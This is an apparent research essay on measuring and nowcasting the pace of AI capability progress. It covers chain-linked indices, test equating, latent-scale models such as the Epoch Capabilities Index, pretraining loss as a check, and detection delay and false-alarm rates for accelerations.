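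The same idea suits a nowcast of the pace of progress, which needs gains rather than levels. We would measure the frontier's gain in logits on the old version up to the month of the change, and on the new version from then on. This requires testing the current record-holder on the new version, so that the next gain has a starting point. Adding up these gains gives the same result as shifting the logit, just as chaining percentage changes gives the same result as scaling, so it has the same problem with slopes.

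Chain-linked indices can also drift. Suppose one of two products halves in price one month and returns to its old price the next, while the other's price stays the same. An index that starts at 100 and averages the two percentage changes falls by 25% in the first month and rises by 50% in the second, ending at 112.5 even though both prices are back where they started. More frequent linking is therefore not always better, especially when the data are noisy.

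Schools and testing agencies need a given score, such as 600, to mean the same on two versions of an exam, so that a student's result doesn't depend on which version they took. The methods for achieving this are called test equating. The agency either gives both versions to the same people or includes some of the same questions in both. Truong and Koyejo list test equating among the tools that AI evaluation could borrow from psychology.

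Equating two versions of a test requires that they measure the same skills about equally precisely. Enough test-takers, spread over the whole range of ability, must have taken both versions to estimate the conversion. The conversion must also be the same for different groups of people, and converting a score to the other version and back must return the original score. Ordinary regression of one score on the other fails this last condition because it pulls predictions towards the average in both directions.

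A price index doesn't need any of this, because its basket is supposed to change along with what people buy. For AI, chain-linking would be enough to estimate how fast models are improving at whatever tasks currently challenge them, but measuring how far today's models are above those of 2023 would require something close to equating.

Few benchmark changes meet the conditions for converting old scores into new ones. METR's new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, so no single ratio converts old time horizons into new ones. SWE-Bench Pro may well require different skills from its predecessor. Fewer models than expected have scores on both versions of a benchmark, even though taking one test doesn't affect a model's performance on the next. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes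 to the software around them, and others had been too far from the frontier to matter. The models that remain tend to be recent and similar in capability, which makes it hard to estimate the slope relating old scores to new ones.

Questions shared between versions may be more useful. FrontierMath's correction left 203 problems unchanged, and METR kept 102 tasks unchanged. With results for individual questions, an analyst could re-score every old run on the unchanged ones and get a consistent series without testing any model again. The series would be noisier, and all the runs would still need to have used the same set-up. The alternative is to treat each version as a separate test and fit all of them jointly.

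### Changes that nobody recorded

All these methods require knowing that the test changed, but data collected from many places often don't show it. Ho and colleagues note that the external scores in their dataset generally come from models running on different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts.

In a factor model, an unrecorded change in difficulty looks like one very large gain. Suppose a benchmark's monthly gains have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits over 47 months, and a correction like FrontierMath's adds 1.9 logits in one month. The standard deviation rises to 0.4, so the real movements in the standardized series are a quarter smaller than they would be without the false gain. The false gain is about 4.6 new standard deviations above the mean, so the five-standard-deviation rule that Altissimo and colleagues used would not remove it.

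The change does limited damage to the trend as long as it affects only one series. In an equally weighted average of 40 benchmarks, it adds a false gain of 0.05 logits, a little over a quarter of a normal month's progress, in that month only. The model treats the rest of the jump as idiosyncratic.

A change in slope has a longer-lasting effect because it changes the series' loading. If half the benchmarks respond twice as strongly to capability after a certain date, one factor can no longer describe the panel. A principal component analysis may then find a false second factor, like those that saturation creates, because the benchmarks moved together in one proportion before the change and in another after it.

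Changes that affect many series at once are harder to handle because averaging does not remove them. If a tester gives models a larger budget on every benchmark, all the scores rise together, as they would with a major new model. If the change instead doubles every loading, the panel still has only one factor, but progress seems to be twice as fast from that month on. An analyst can't distinguish this from a real acceleration using the scores alone.

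A gradual change is the worst case for smooth principal components. Suppose larger budgets add half a logit to each of 40 benchmarks, and testers adopt the larger budgets one benchmark at a time over a year. This adds about 0.04 logits a month to the average, which makes progress look 25% faster for that year. Because the extra gain is slow and common to the whole panel, the method would include it in the trend.

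The best safeguard is probably to keep testing a few old models. Their capability does not change, so if their scores rise, the test or the set-up must have changed. Models with downloadable weights are the best choice, because no company can withdraw or update a copy that a tester has saved. One reference model isn't enough, since METR's new software lowered the scores of GPT-4o and o3 without significantly changing those of the other three models METR compared. Larger budgets may also help new models more than old ones. To measure this, testers would have to run current frontier models under both the old and new settings, at least in the month when they switch.

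## Models that place all benchmarks on one capability scale

We can treat different versions of a test as separate tests and estimate how hard each one is, instead of converting scores from the old version to the new one. A latent-scale model estimates difficulty this way for a whole collection of benchmarks at once. It explains each score by three unobserved numbers: the AI model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope. Models of this kind come from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

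### Estimating capability, difficulty and slope together

The model uses the same S-shaped curve as before, so the logit of a score is again α(C − D). It estimates the capability C, the difficulty D and the slope α from the scores of AI models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

Suppose an old AI model scores 50% on benchmark X. A second model scores 88% on X and 12% on a harder benchmark, Y. A new model scores 50% on Y and has never taken X. If both slopes are 1, the second model is two units above the difficulty of X and two units below that of Y. The new model is therefore four units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common.

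A fourth model scores 95% on X and 50% on Y. It is about one logit ahead of the second model on X and two logits ahead on Y, so Y must have twice the slope of X. With that slope, the second model's score of 12% on Y puts it only one unit below the difficulty of Y, and the new model's lead over the old one shrinks to three units. Because the fourth model's scores change the estimated gap between two other models, all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes have to be estimated together.

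Because real scores never fit the curves exactly, Ho and colleagues look for the values that minimize the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a penalty on extreme values. The scale is still arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if these are all doubled and the slopes halved. To fix the scale, the researchers give WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each number.

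On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This estimate depends little on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also checked whether companies train for the tests they advertise. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies had reported than on others. That equals two or three months of progress, and chance could explain it. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

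Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates against outside data by comparing them with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A straight line fitted to about 60% of the models predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. The logit of the GPQA Diamond score alone gave 0.75, and the median for 18 single benchmarks was 0.62, so combining benchmarks helped. But the R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because capability and time horizon both rise with release date, and any two measures that do so will agree fairly well.

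Repeating this check with the current index would not give an independent result, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the index's benchmarks.

### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses the same curve but fits it with a Bayesian method, which gives a probability distribution for each number instead of one best value. The distribution shows how uncertain the number is. Epoch AI reports the mean of each model's distribution and an interval that contains 90% of it.

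The method assumes that scores scatter around the curve according to a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. If the curve predicts a score of μ, the standard deviation of the actual score is

2σ(b)√(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ(b) is the noise of benchmark b at a predicted score of 50%. If σ(b) is 10 points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at 95%. The curve is so flat there that the score still says less about capability than one near 50% does, so the index gives less weight to saturated benchmarks without anyone having to drop them.

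Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is two and a half years for WeirdML and eleven months for ARC-AGI.

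After fitting the model, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

The requirement of at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after adjustment for guessing and known errors, excludes models whose scores provide little information about their capability. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including those outside this range. The rule can also delay estimates for the strongest models. A new model that scores above 90% on the older tests and below 10% on the hardest ones has no ECI until it has four scores in between.

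The 2025 paper and the current index use different benchmarks and fitting methods, so comparing them shows how stable the estimates are. The table shows the paper's capabilities converted to the ECI scale using the same two anchors. The last column comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Model | 2025 paper, converted | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
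| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Among the 15 models for which the paper lists a capability, apart from the anchors, the largest difference is 2.3 points, or about two months of progress. This close agreement is reassuring, although the two sets of estimates use many of the same scores and the same S-shaped curve.

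### What a common scale repairs

Scores change less with capability when they are near 0% or 100%. A latent-scale model, like the conversion to logits, accounts for this, so it removes the false halts in progress and false leading indicators that saturation creates.

Missing scores are also much less of a problem because the model uses only the scores that exist. A benchmark can therefore start late or stop early. The model makes no assumption about release dates, so capability can rise at any pace without violating stationarity.

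When a new version of a test replaces an old one, the two count as separate benchmarks. The ECI includes both versions of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI rescales scores on the old version to account for its faulty problems. If a model has scores on both versions, only the new one counts. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice but discards the most direct evidence of how the two versions compare.

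Selective reporting and unrecorded changes in testing still bias the estimates. The statistical model also forces different skills onto one scale. For example, Ho and colleagues' fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images.

The weights can also be arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, because the model uses only average scores and not the answers to individual questions.

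Finally, past ECI values change because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a new benchmark can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. Anyone who wants to know what the index showed at an earlier date has to save each vintage.

### Precision at the frontier

A near-perfect score shows that an AI model has at least a certain level of capability but puts hardly any upper limit on it, and no statistical model can recover information that the scores don't contain.

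The September 2026 data do show wider intervals for the newest models.

| Model | ECI | Points above GPT-5 | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | −0.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 11.7 | 5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 |

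It would be wrong to attribute all of this to saturation. The gap between the two anchors defines the size of a point, so if the fit gets that gap wrong by 10%, it also gets Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 wrong by about 10%. This error grows with distance from the anchors, even if the benchmarks are perfectly informative. (The data's notes mention 500 bootstrap samples, meaning refits on resampled data, so the intervals may not come from the Bayesian method.)

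Distance from the anchor does not fully explain the wide intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI as the anchor, GPT-5, but its interval is twice as wide as GPT-5.1's, perhaps because GPT-5.1 is more similar to GPT-5. Anchoring the scale to a 2026 model could separate the causes. If the intervals for the top models stayed wide, the problem would be too little information at the frontier.

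The estimates for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.4 points of each other, but their intervals are about six points wide. Because the estimates share some of their error, the models' ranking is somewhat less uncertain than the overlapping intervals suggest, but it is still too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

The uncertainty matters more for the pace. Claude Fable 5 came out ten months after GPT-5 and scores 12.5 points higher, a pace of 15 points a year. The interval on its score implies a pace between 11 and 19 points a year, so these scores are compatible with either a slowdown or a speed-up of a quarter.

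### Whether equal intervals mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other measures need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a linear rise in the ECI corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

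Critics argued in August 2026 that with any existing measure of AI capability, we can say that one model is better than another but not how much better. Human intelligence tests have the same problem. The step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists construct the scale that way.

The intervals on the capability scale depend on the assumed curve. With an S-shaped curve, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 73% takes about as much added capability as raising it from 88% to 95%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first increase takes more than three times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both and got an R² of 0.864 with the S-shaped curve and 0.868 with the straight line, so they had no reason to prefer either based on the data.

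As long as all benchmarks have the same curve, the choice of curve affects the capability estimates of individual models more than the trend over several years. This is because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is in the middle of another's range.

The more serious difficulty is that harder benchmarks may have systematically different slopes. Suppose capability C rises by one unit a year from 0 to 4, and every benchmark has a slope of 2. Now define another scale,

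C* = C + C²/8.

On this scale, the pace of progress doubles over the four years. If we also let the slope of each benchmark fall with its difficulty, from 2 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, S-shaped curves on the new scale reproduce the old scores to within about three percentage points. The typical prediction error in Ho and colleagues' fit is larger, at ten points, so we could hardly use real data to distinguish steady progress from progress that doubles its pace.

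Scores mainly determine the product of a benchmark's slope and the pace of capability growth. If the frontier's yearly gain in logits on current benchmarks triples, capability may be rising three times as fast, or the new benchmarks may be three times as steep. The penalty in the 2025 fit and the priors in the current index both favour similar slopes, which is a reasonable default assumption rather than an empirical finding about AI.

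Critics also argue that people design benchmarks around current models. A benchmark stays in use only if it separates the leading models well. Many tests from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If newer tests are steeper for this reason, and the fit pulls all slopes toward a common value, some of that steepness will look like faster progress.

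There is some evidence that newer benchmarks have steeper slopes. In a calculation with the public ECI data, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times those of older ones, and about twice when the fit did not pull the slopes towards each other. If the ratio were 2 instead of 1.5, an apparent doubling of the pace, such as the one in 2024, would shrink to an increase of about 50%.

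The correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and the models' ranks is very weak evidence that the ECI hardly depends on its intervals, although people commonly cite it for that claim. In the example above, if models are evenly spread between 0 and 4, C and C* have a correlation of 0.996, even though progress is steady on one scale and doubles its pace on the other. Ranks would also be a poor measure of progress, since a company could raise the top rank by a hundred places just by releasing a hundred small updates.

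A better reply is that other measures also sped up in 2024. Still, these measures mostly combine tests built at different times, so they could share the distortion. A single benchmark covering many years would avoid this problem, but Epoch AI says the shortage of such benchmarks is the limiting factor in its analysis.

The objection seems right about comparisons over long periods, because nobody can show that progress from 2023 to 2024 and progress from 2025 to 2026 are measured in the same units. It matters much less over short periods. In the example, the size of a unit changes by about a fifth each year, so a pace that suddenly doubled within a few months would be visible on either scale. A nowcast can therefore still warn of a sharp acceleration, but an apparent gradual acceleration could come from the changing size of the unit.

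The post *AI Benchmarking Has a Y-Axis Problem* recommends tracking specific milestones, samples of models' work, and data on use and economic effects instead of a single number. It concedes that the economic data are "laggier and harder to measure". Economic data are therefore useful for checking a nowcast later but are a poor substitute for it.

### Adding a slowly changing trend

The ECI estimates each model's capability but does not model a trend over time. Epoch AI then fits straight lines to the scores of the record-setting models, which assumes a constant pace within each period. Ho and colleagues look for accelerations with a method that allows a single break, though they note that real accelerations might be more continuous.

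A single model could estimate the capability scale and a gradually changing pace of progress together. No published model seems to do this, so the three-part design below is untested on real benchmarks.

1. The trend G rises each month by the current pace v, and the pace itself drifts: v(t) = v(t−1) + w(t), where w(t) is a small random change. To be exact, G(t) = G(t−1) + [v(t−1) + v(t)]/2.
2. The capability of a leading developer's main model is C = G(t) + u, where t is its release month and u is the amount by which it happens to be above or below the trend.
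3. Every score follows the S-shaped curve with the benchmark's own difficulty and slope, as in the ECI.

Choosing the main models by name is better than choosing them by whether they set a record, because records are partly luck. The other models stay in the data, each with its own capability, because their scores help estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.

A month without a major release adds no information about the trend, so the statistical model's estimate continues at the current pace and becomes less certain. A series of record highs would show zero progress that month. More frequent releases don't by themselves raise the estimated rate of progress, because the trend depends on how capable models are at given dates, not on how many there are.

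The closest published work is *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). It assumes that each new release in a family, such as Anthropic's Opus models, is probably better than the last, and that the expected gain grows with the time between releases. It needs such assumptions because it estimates four skills from a table with only 6% of its cells filled. The paper also suggests adding a ceiling to each benchmark's curve, so that flawed questions don't look like very difficult ones. The combined model could use the same ceiling.

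How quickly the trend responds depends on how much the pace is allowed to drift. The table is based on one main model a month, whose estimated capability is typically 1.5 ECI points above or below the trend. For comparison, the record-setting models since September 2024 lie about one point from Epoch AI's straight line.

| Assumed typical change in pace over a year | Standard error of the current pace | Months of data before at least half of a lasting change shows |
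|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 1.6 points a year | 8 |
| 4 points a year | 2.7 points a year | 6 |
| 8 points a year | 4.4 points a year | 4 |

With the middle setting, a current pace of 14 points a year would have a 90% interval from about 10 to 18. To match the one-year cut-off, at which half of a twelve-month wave passes through, we would have to assume that the pace typically changes by about 17 points a year within one year, which is more than the pace itself. A cut-off nearer two years therefore seems more realistic for these data, although the trend would respond more slowly to changes.

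### Updating it each month

At the end of each month, the analyst adds the new models, scores and benchmarks, refits everything, and records the new estimates of G and v. Most of the change in these estimates comes from the gap between the latest release and its forecast. With the middle setting, a main model three points above the forecast raises the estimated trend by 0.9 points and the estimated pace by 2 points a year. If the next releases fall back to the old trend, the estimated pace falls again.

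The refit also revises the estimates for earlier months, because later releases show whether a surprise lasted, so an analyst should store both the original estimate and the revised one. The anchors should stay the same from month to month. Otherwise, a change in the size of one point on the scale will look like a change in the pace of progress.

The estimated trend can reinforce itself. The model estimates a new release's capability by combining the trend's prediction with an estimate from the release's benchmark scores, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. Suppose the prediction has a standard error of 2 points. If the score-based estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, it gets 64% of the weight. If saturation raises that error to 4 points, it gets 20%, and the model at first misses most of a real acceleration.

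The four-skill index had a similar problem. No frontier model had been tested on the old question-answering benchmarks that best define one of its skills, so the estimates of that skill for recent models came from assumptions rather than scores. The researchers left that skill out of their forecasts.

A simple safeguard is to also estimate the capabilities without a trend, as the ECI does, and then fit the drifting trend to those estimates. Repeating the fit for many plausible sets of capabilities includes their uncertainty in the trend estimate. If the two versions disagree about the latest months, the scores probably contain too little information to support a nowcast.

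### What it keeps of the cross-sectional filter

The combined model still averages many noisy series to find what they have in common, and gives more weight to the informative ones. But its weights change as AI models saturate one benchmark and start to make progress on the next. Smooth principal components would keep the old weights until someone re-estimated them.

Smooth components were attractive for GDP because leading and lagging series could be used in place of later data. A model with only one common component loses this advantage. Its estimates can only be smoothed by averaging over time, so we can't tell whether a jump was the start of a lasting change until later releases.

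The model can include leading series if anyone finds them. For example, if spending on computing capacity reliably predicted the pace of progress six months ahead, one could add an equation linking this month's spending to v(t+6). The estimated link would determine how much the spending data affected the nowcast. With fewer than four years of data, however, the estimate would be so uncertain that the new series might add little.

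## Testing a capability nowcast

Economists could rank their nowcasts by checking them against later GDP data. AI capability has no fully equivalent check. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every existing measure tracks something related to AI capability but not identical to it. Several measures can still test part of what a nowcast is supposed to do, as long as they don't share its benchmarks or ceilings.

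### Possible targets

A nowcast is easiest to test against a later estimate of the same index. At the end of March, an analyst would record the estimated pace for March, then compare it a year later with the ECI's estimate for March, which would by then include another year of models. This tests whether the nowcast was timely, but not whether the index measures the right thing, because both estimates use the same benchmarks. If newer benchmarks are steeper, both estimates will show an acceleration that never happened, and the nowcast will still pass the test. The comparison also favours latent-scale models over smooth components, because the ECI assumes the same S-shaped curve as latent-scale models.

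Splitting the benchmarks at random, with one half for the nowcast and the other for the target, removes the direct overlap, but the two halves would still share the same testers and emphasis in training. Separating whole subjects would be stricter, but the result would then depend on the subject. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index. That six-point gap is about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

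A single held-out benchmark often saturates too soon to test a nowcast. In six months, the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning it easily. Epoch AI reported that by October they were winning more than nine games in ten at the basic difficulty setting. Other tests are still too hard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee. A pass-or-fail test this hard shows no progress until the first model passes.

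METR's time horizon used to be the best outside check. Epoch AI now includes it in the ECI, so an analyst would have to remove it from the index before using it as a target. METR also can't reliably estimate a horizon much longer than its longest tasks, and models were already saturating those tasks earlier in 2026. GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, and the horizon used to roughly double with every five-point gain in ECI. If that relation still holds, a model with an ECI of 162, the frontier in June 2026, would have a horizon of about 20 hours. A model at 174 would have a horizon of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, and METR would need many tasks at least that long to measure it.

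The two measures gave different dates for the acceleration even when the ceiling was far away. The ECI's acceleration dates from April 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. A nowcast that placed the acceleration in April could therefore be right by the ECI but half a year early by the time horizon.

### Text-prediction loss

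Pretraining loss is a target with no connection to benchmarks. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies base shared limits partly on it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

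The first drawback, that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, matters most here. In this second stage of training, models learn to solve problems and write code from feedback on their attempts. Kaplan compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The AECI scores in the table below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses come from 极客慢生活's column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). The table's last column shows Epoch AI's scores from September.

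| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points less than o3 despite having a lower (better) loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are 27 ECI points apart. A nowcast that detected the acceleration of 2024 would have looked wrong if judged against loss.

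Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss. Ivanov predicts the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and the perplexity of their base models. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best such models improved (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed frontier models.

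Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Nobody has much reason to cheat a nowcast this way, but innocent differences between companies can also make loss misleading, because, as Mowshowitz points out, it depends on the training data and on how a model splits text into pieces. The third objection, that a limit on loss would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning, is more about policy than measurement.

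Loss would probably be more useful as an input to the nowcast than as a target. Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a developer knows it before anyone can run the finished model on a benchmark. That makes it one of the few plausible leading series. It would help only if companies published it regularly, including for unreleased models.

### A test using the data of the time

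A fair test gives each method only what an analyst had on the date of the nowcast. Deleting later models from today's table is not enough, because testers have since run old models on newer tests. The procedure would be:

1. For each month, rebuild the table from saved vintages, using only scores that someone had published by then.
2. Choose every setting from that table alone, including the number of components and how much the pace may drift.
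3. Record the estimated current pace and a forecast of the next record model's score, with a 90% interval.
4. A month later, record how much the new data changed the estimate.
5. Once the target is available, calculate the mean squared error, the average revision, and how often the interval contained the outcome.

The comparison should include four methods: a straight line through the records, ordinary principal components, smooth principal components, and a latent-scale model with a drifting pace. The straight line is the baseline because it takes only minutes to fit. Both principal-component methods should use the same monthly gains in logits, so that any difference between their results comes from the smooth version favoring slow movements. Letting the pace drift in the latent-scale model is worth the extra effort only if the model outperforms the line.

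The main difficulty is the shortage of data. If estimating the weights uses the first 24 of the panel's 47 months and the target needs 12 months of later data, only 11 nowcasts remain. Their errors would be so closely related that the 11 nowcasts would provide little more than one independent comparison. Even if the errors were independent, one method would have to beat another in at least ten of the eleven months for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

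Forecasts of the next record can be tested without such a wait. Epoch AI's April report compared curves in a similar way, by their errors on data left out of the fit. The table below applies this test to the straight line, using the September scores. Each forecast comes from a line fitted to all the earlier records since o1-mini.

| Next record | Forecast | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 152.6 | 150.3 | −2.3 |
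| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | 153.1 | 153.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December) | 153.9 | 155.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March) | 157.2 | 158.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 159.4 | 161.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 161.8 | 162.5 | 0.7 |

The line's root-mean-square error is 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress. Predicting that the next record will equal the last one gives an error of 2.0 points. More elaborate methods have little room to improve on the line, because part of its error is the scatter of individual models around any trend. The table overstates the line's accuracy, since it uses scores re-estimated in September and takes as given which models set records. The last three records all beat their forecasts, which may mean that progress is speeding up, but three is a very small sample.

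### The forecast for November 2026

Epoch AI also extended its September line to forecast 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. According to Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now top the index. The check below uses a provisional score of 174 for both.

A score of 174 is six points above the line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. It is also very close to the interval's upper limit, which rose from 173.7 on 5 November to 174.4 on 19 November, so rounding alone could put the models inside or outside the interval. If the forecast was sound, a record should fall above the limit about one time in twenty. The two models are not independent tests of the forecast, because any error in the line or the scale affects both.

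Most of the interval's width above the line comes from uncertainty in the scores. The standard formula for a straight-line fit treats the thirteen record scores as exact and gives a much narrower interval of 165.5 to 170.5. Epoch AI instead refitted the line in each of its 500 bootstrap samples, then added the scatter of models around it. This method includes uncertainty in the size of a point on the scale, which depends on the gap between the two anchor models.

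The scale probably changed between September and November, so the six points are probably not a big surprise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's article. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's article and 166 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in an earlier vintage to 153.1 in September. The fitting method may also have changed, since Epoch AI's current methodology describes a Bayesian fit rather than bootstrap samples.

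The autumn revisions increased GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5 by 8%, and later increased Claude Fable 5.1's lead by 14%. If the revisions stretched the whole scale above GPT-5, we can convert a November score of 174 back to the September scale.

| Change in the scale since September | Equivalent September score | Points above the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174.0 | 6.0 |
| The first revision only | 172.1 | 4.1 |
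| Both revisions | 169.4 | 1.3 |

Epoch AI's autumn scores are whole numbers, so the last equivalent could be anywhere from 167.5 to 171.7. The revisions may also have come from new test results for those two models, in which case the first row is more accurate.

The November scores fit both a doubling of the pace in June and no acceleration, depending on which row is used. If the pace had doubled, a record in mid-November would have been six points above the old line, as in the first row. If it had not changed, the record would have been about on the line, and the third row is well within the usual scatter.

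Other figures suggest that the jump is real but leave its size uncertain. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is five points above GPT-6 Astra on a different index, and Claude Fable 5.2 is higher still. But Claude Opus 5.5 is also two points above GPT-6 Astra on that index, while the two were level on the ECI in October. Ivanov, writing on 30 November, cites 16.6 points a year for Epoch AI's frontier trend. Adding records of 166.5 in September and 174 in November to the September data raises the slope to only about 15.5, so re-estimated scores may account for part of the difference.

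A cleaner check would be to refit the line to the current scores of the thirteen records up to June and measure how far above it the November models are. Using one vintage of scores throughout removes the change of scale, but the check no longer tests what an analyst could have known in September.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how soon their method would detect an acceleration in capability growth. In a typical run, they created 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty and 600 simulated AI models spread over ten years, with capability growing several times as fast after a chosen date. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted two joined lines to the estimates for frontier models, and counted the acceleration as detected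 if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

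The method's speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a doubling. An alarm then raises that chance only to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

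Real data would probably take longer than the simulations suggest. The simulations add 60 artificial models a year, all close to the frontier trend, with a typical scatter of about one month's progress. Most real models are well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's data contain thirteen records in 21 months, or only one or two every two or three months.

The method would also have missed the one acceleration in the historical data, even with more than a year of data after it. Ho and colleagues found that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in 2024, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below their threshold of 2. A lower threshold would have caught the acceleration but produced even more false alarms.

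The November intervals give a rough estimate of the current delay. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, new records would rise above the old line by another 1.2 points each month. A typical record would cross the narrow interval's upper limit, 2.5 points above the line, after about two months, and the upper limit of Epoch AI's wider interval after about five. The narrow interval also has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each record. With seven records a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 30%, even if the scale never changes.

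### How Anthropic uses the slope

Anthropic already uses an index of this kind to look for acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, reports that the company introduced the index in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic applies Ho and colleagues' approach to a mix of internal and public benchmarks to produce the AECI scores that Kaplan cites.

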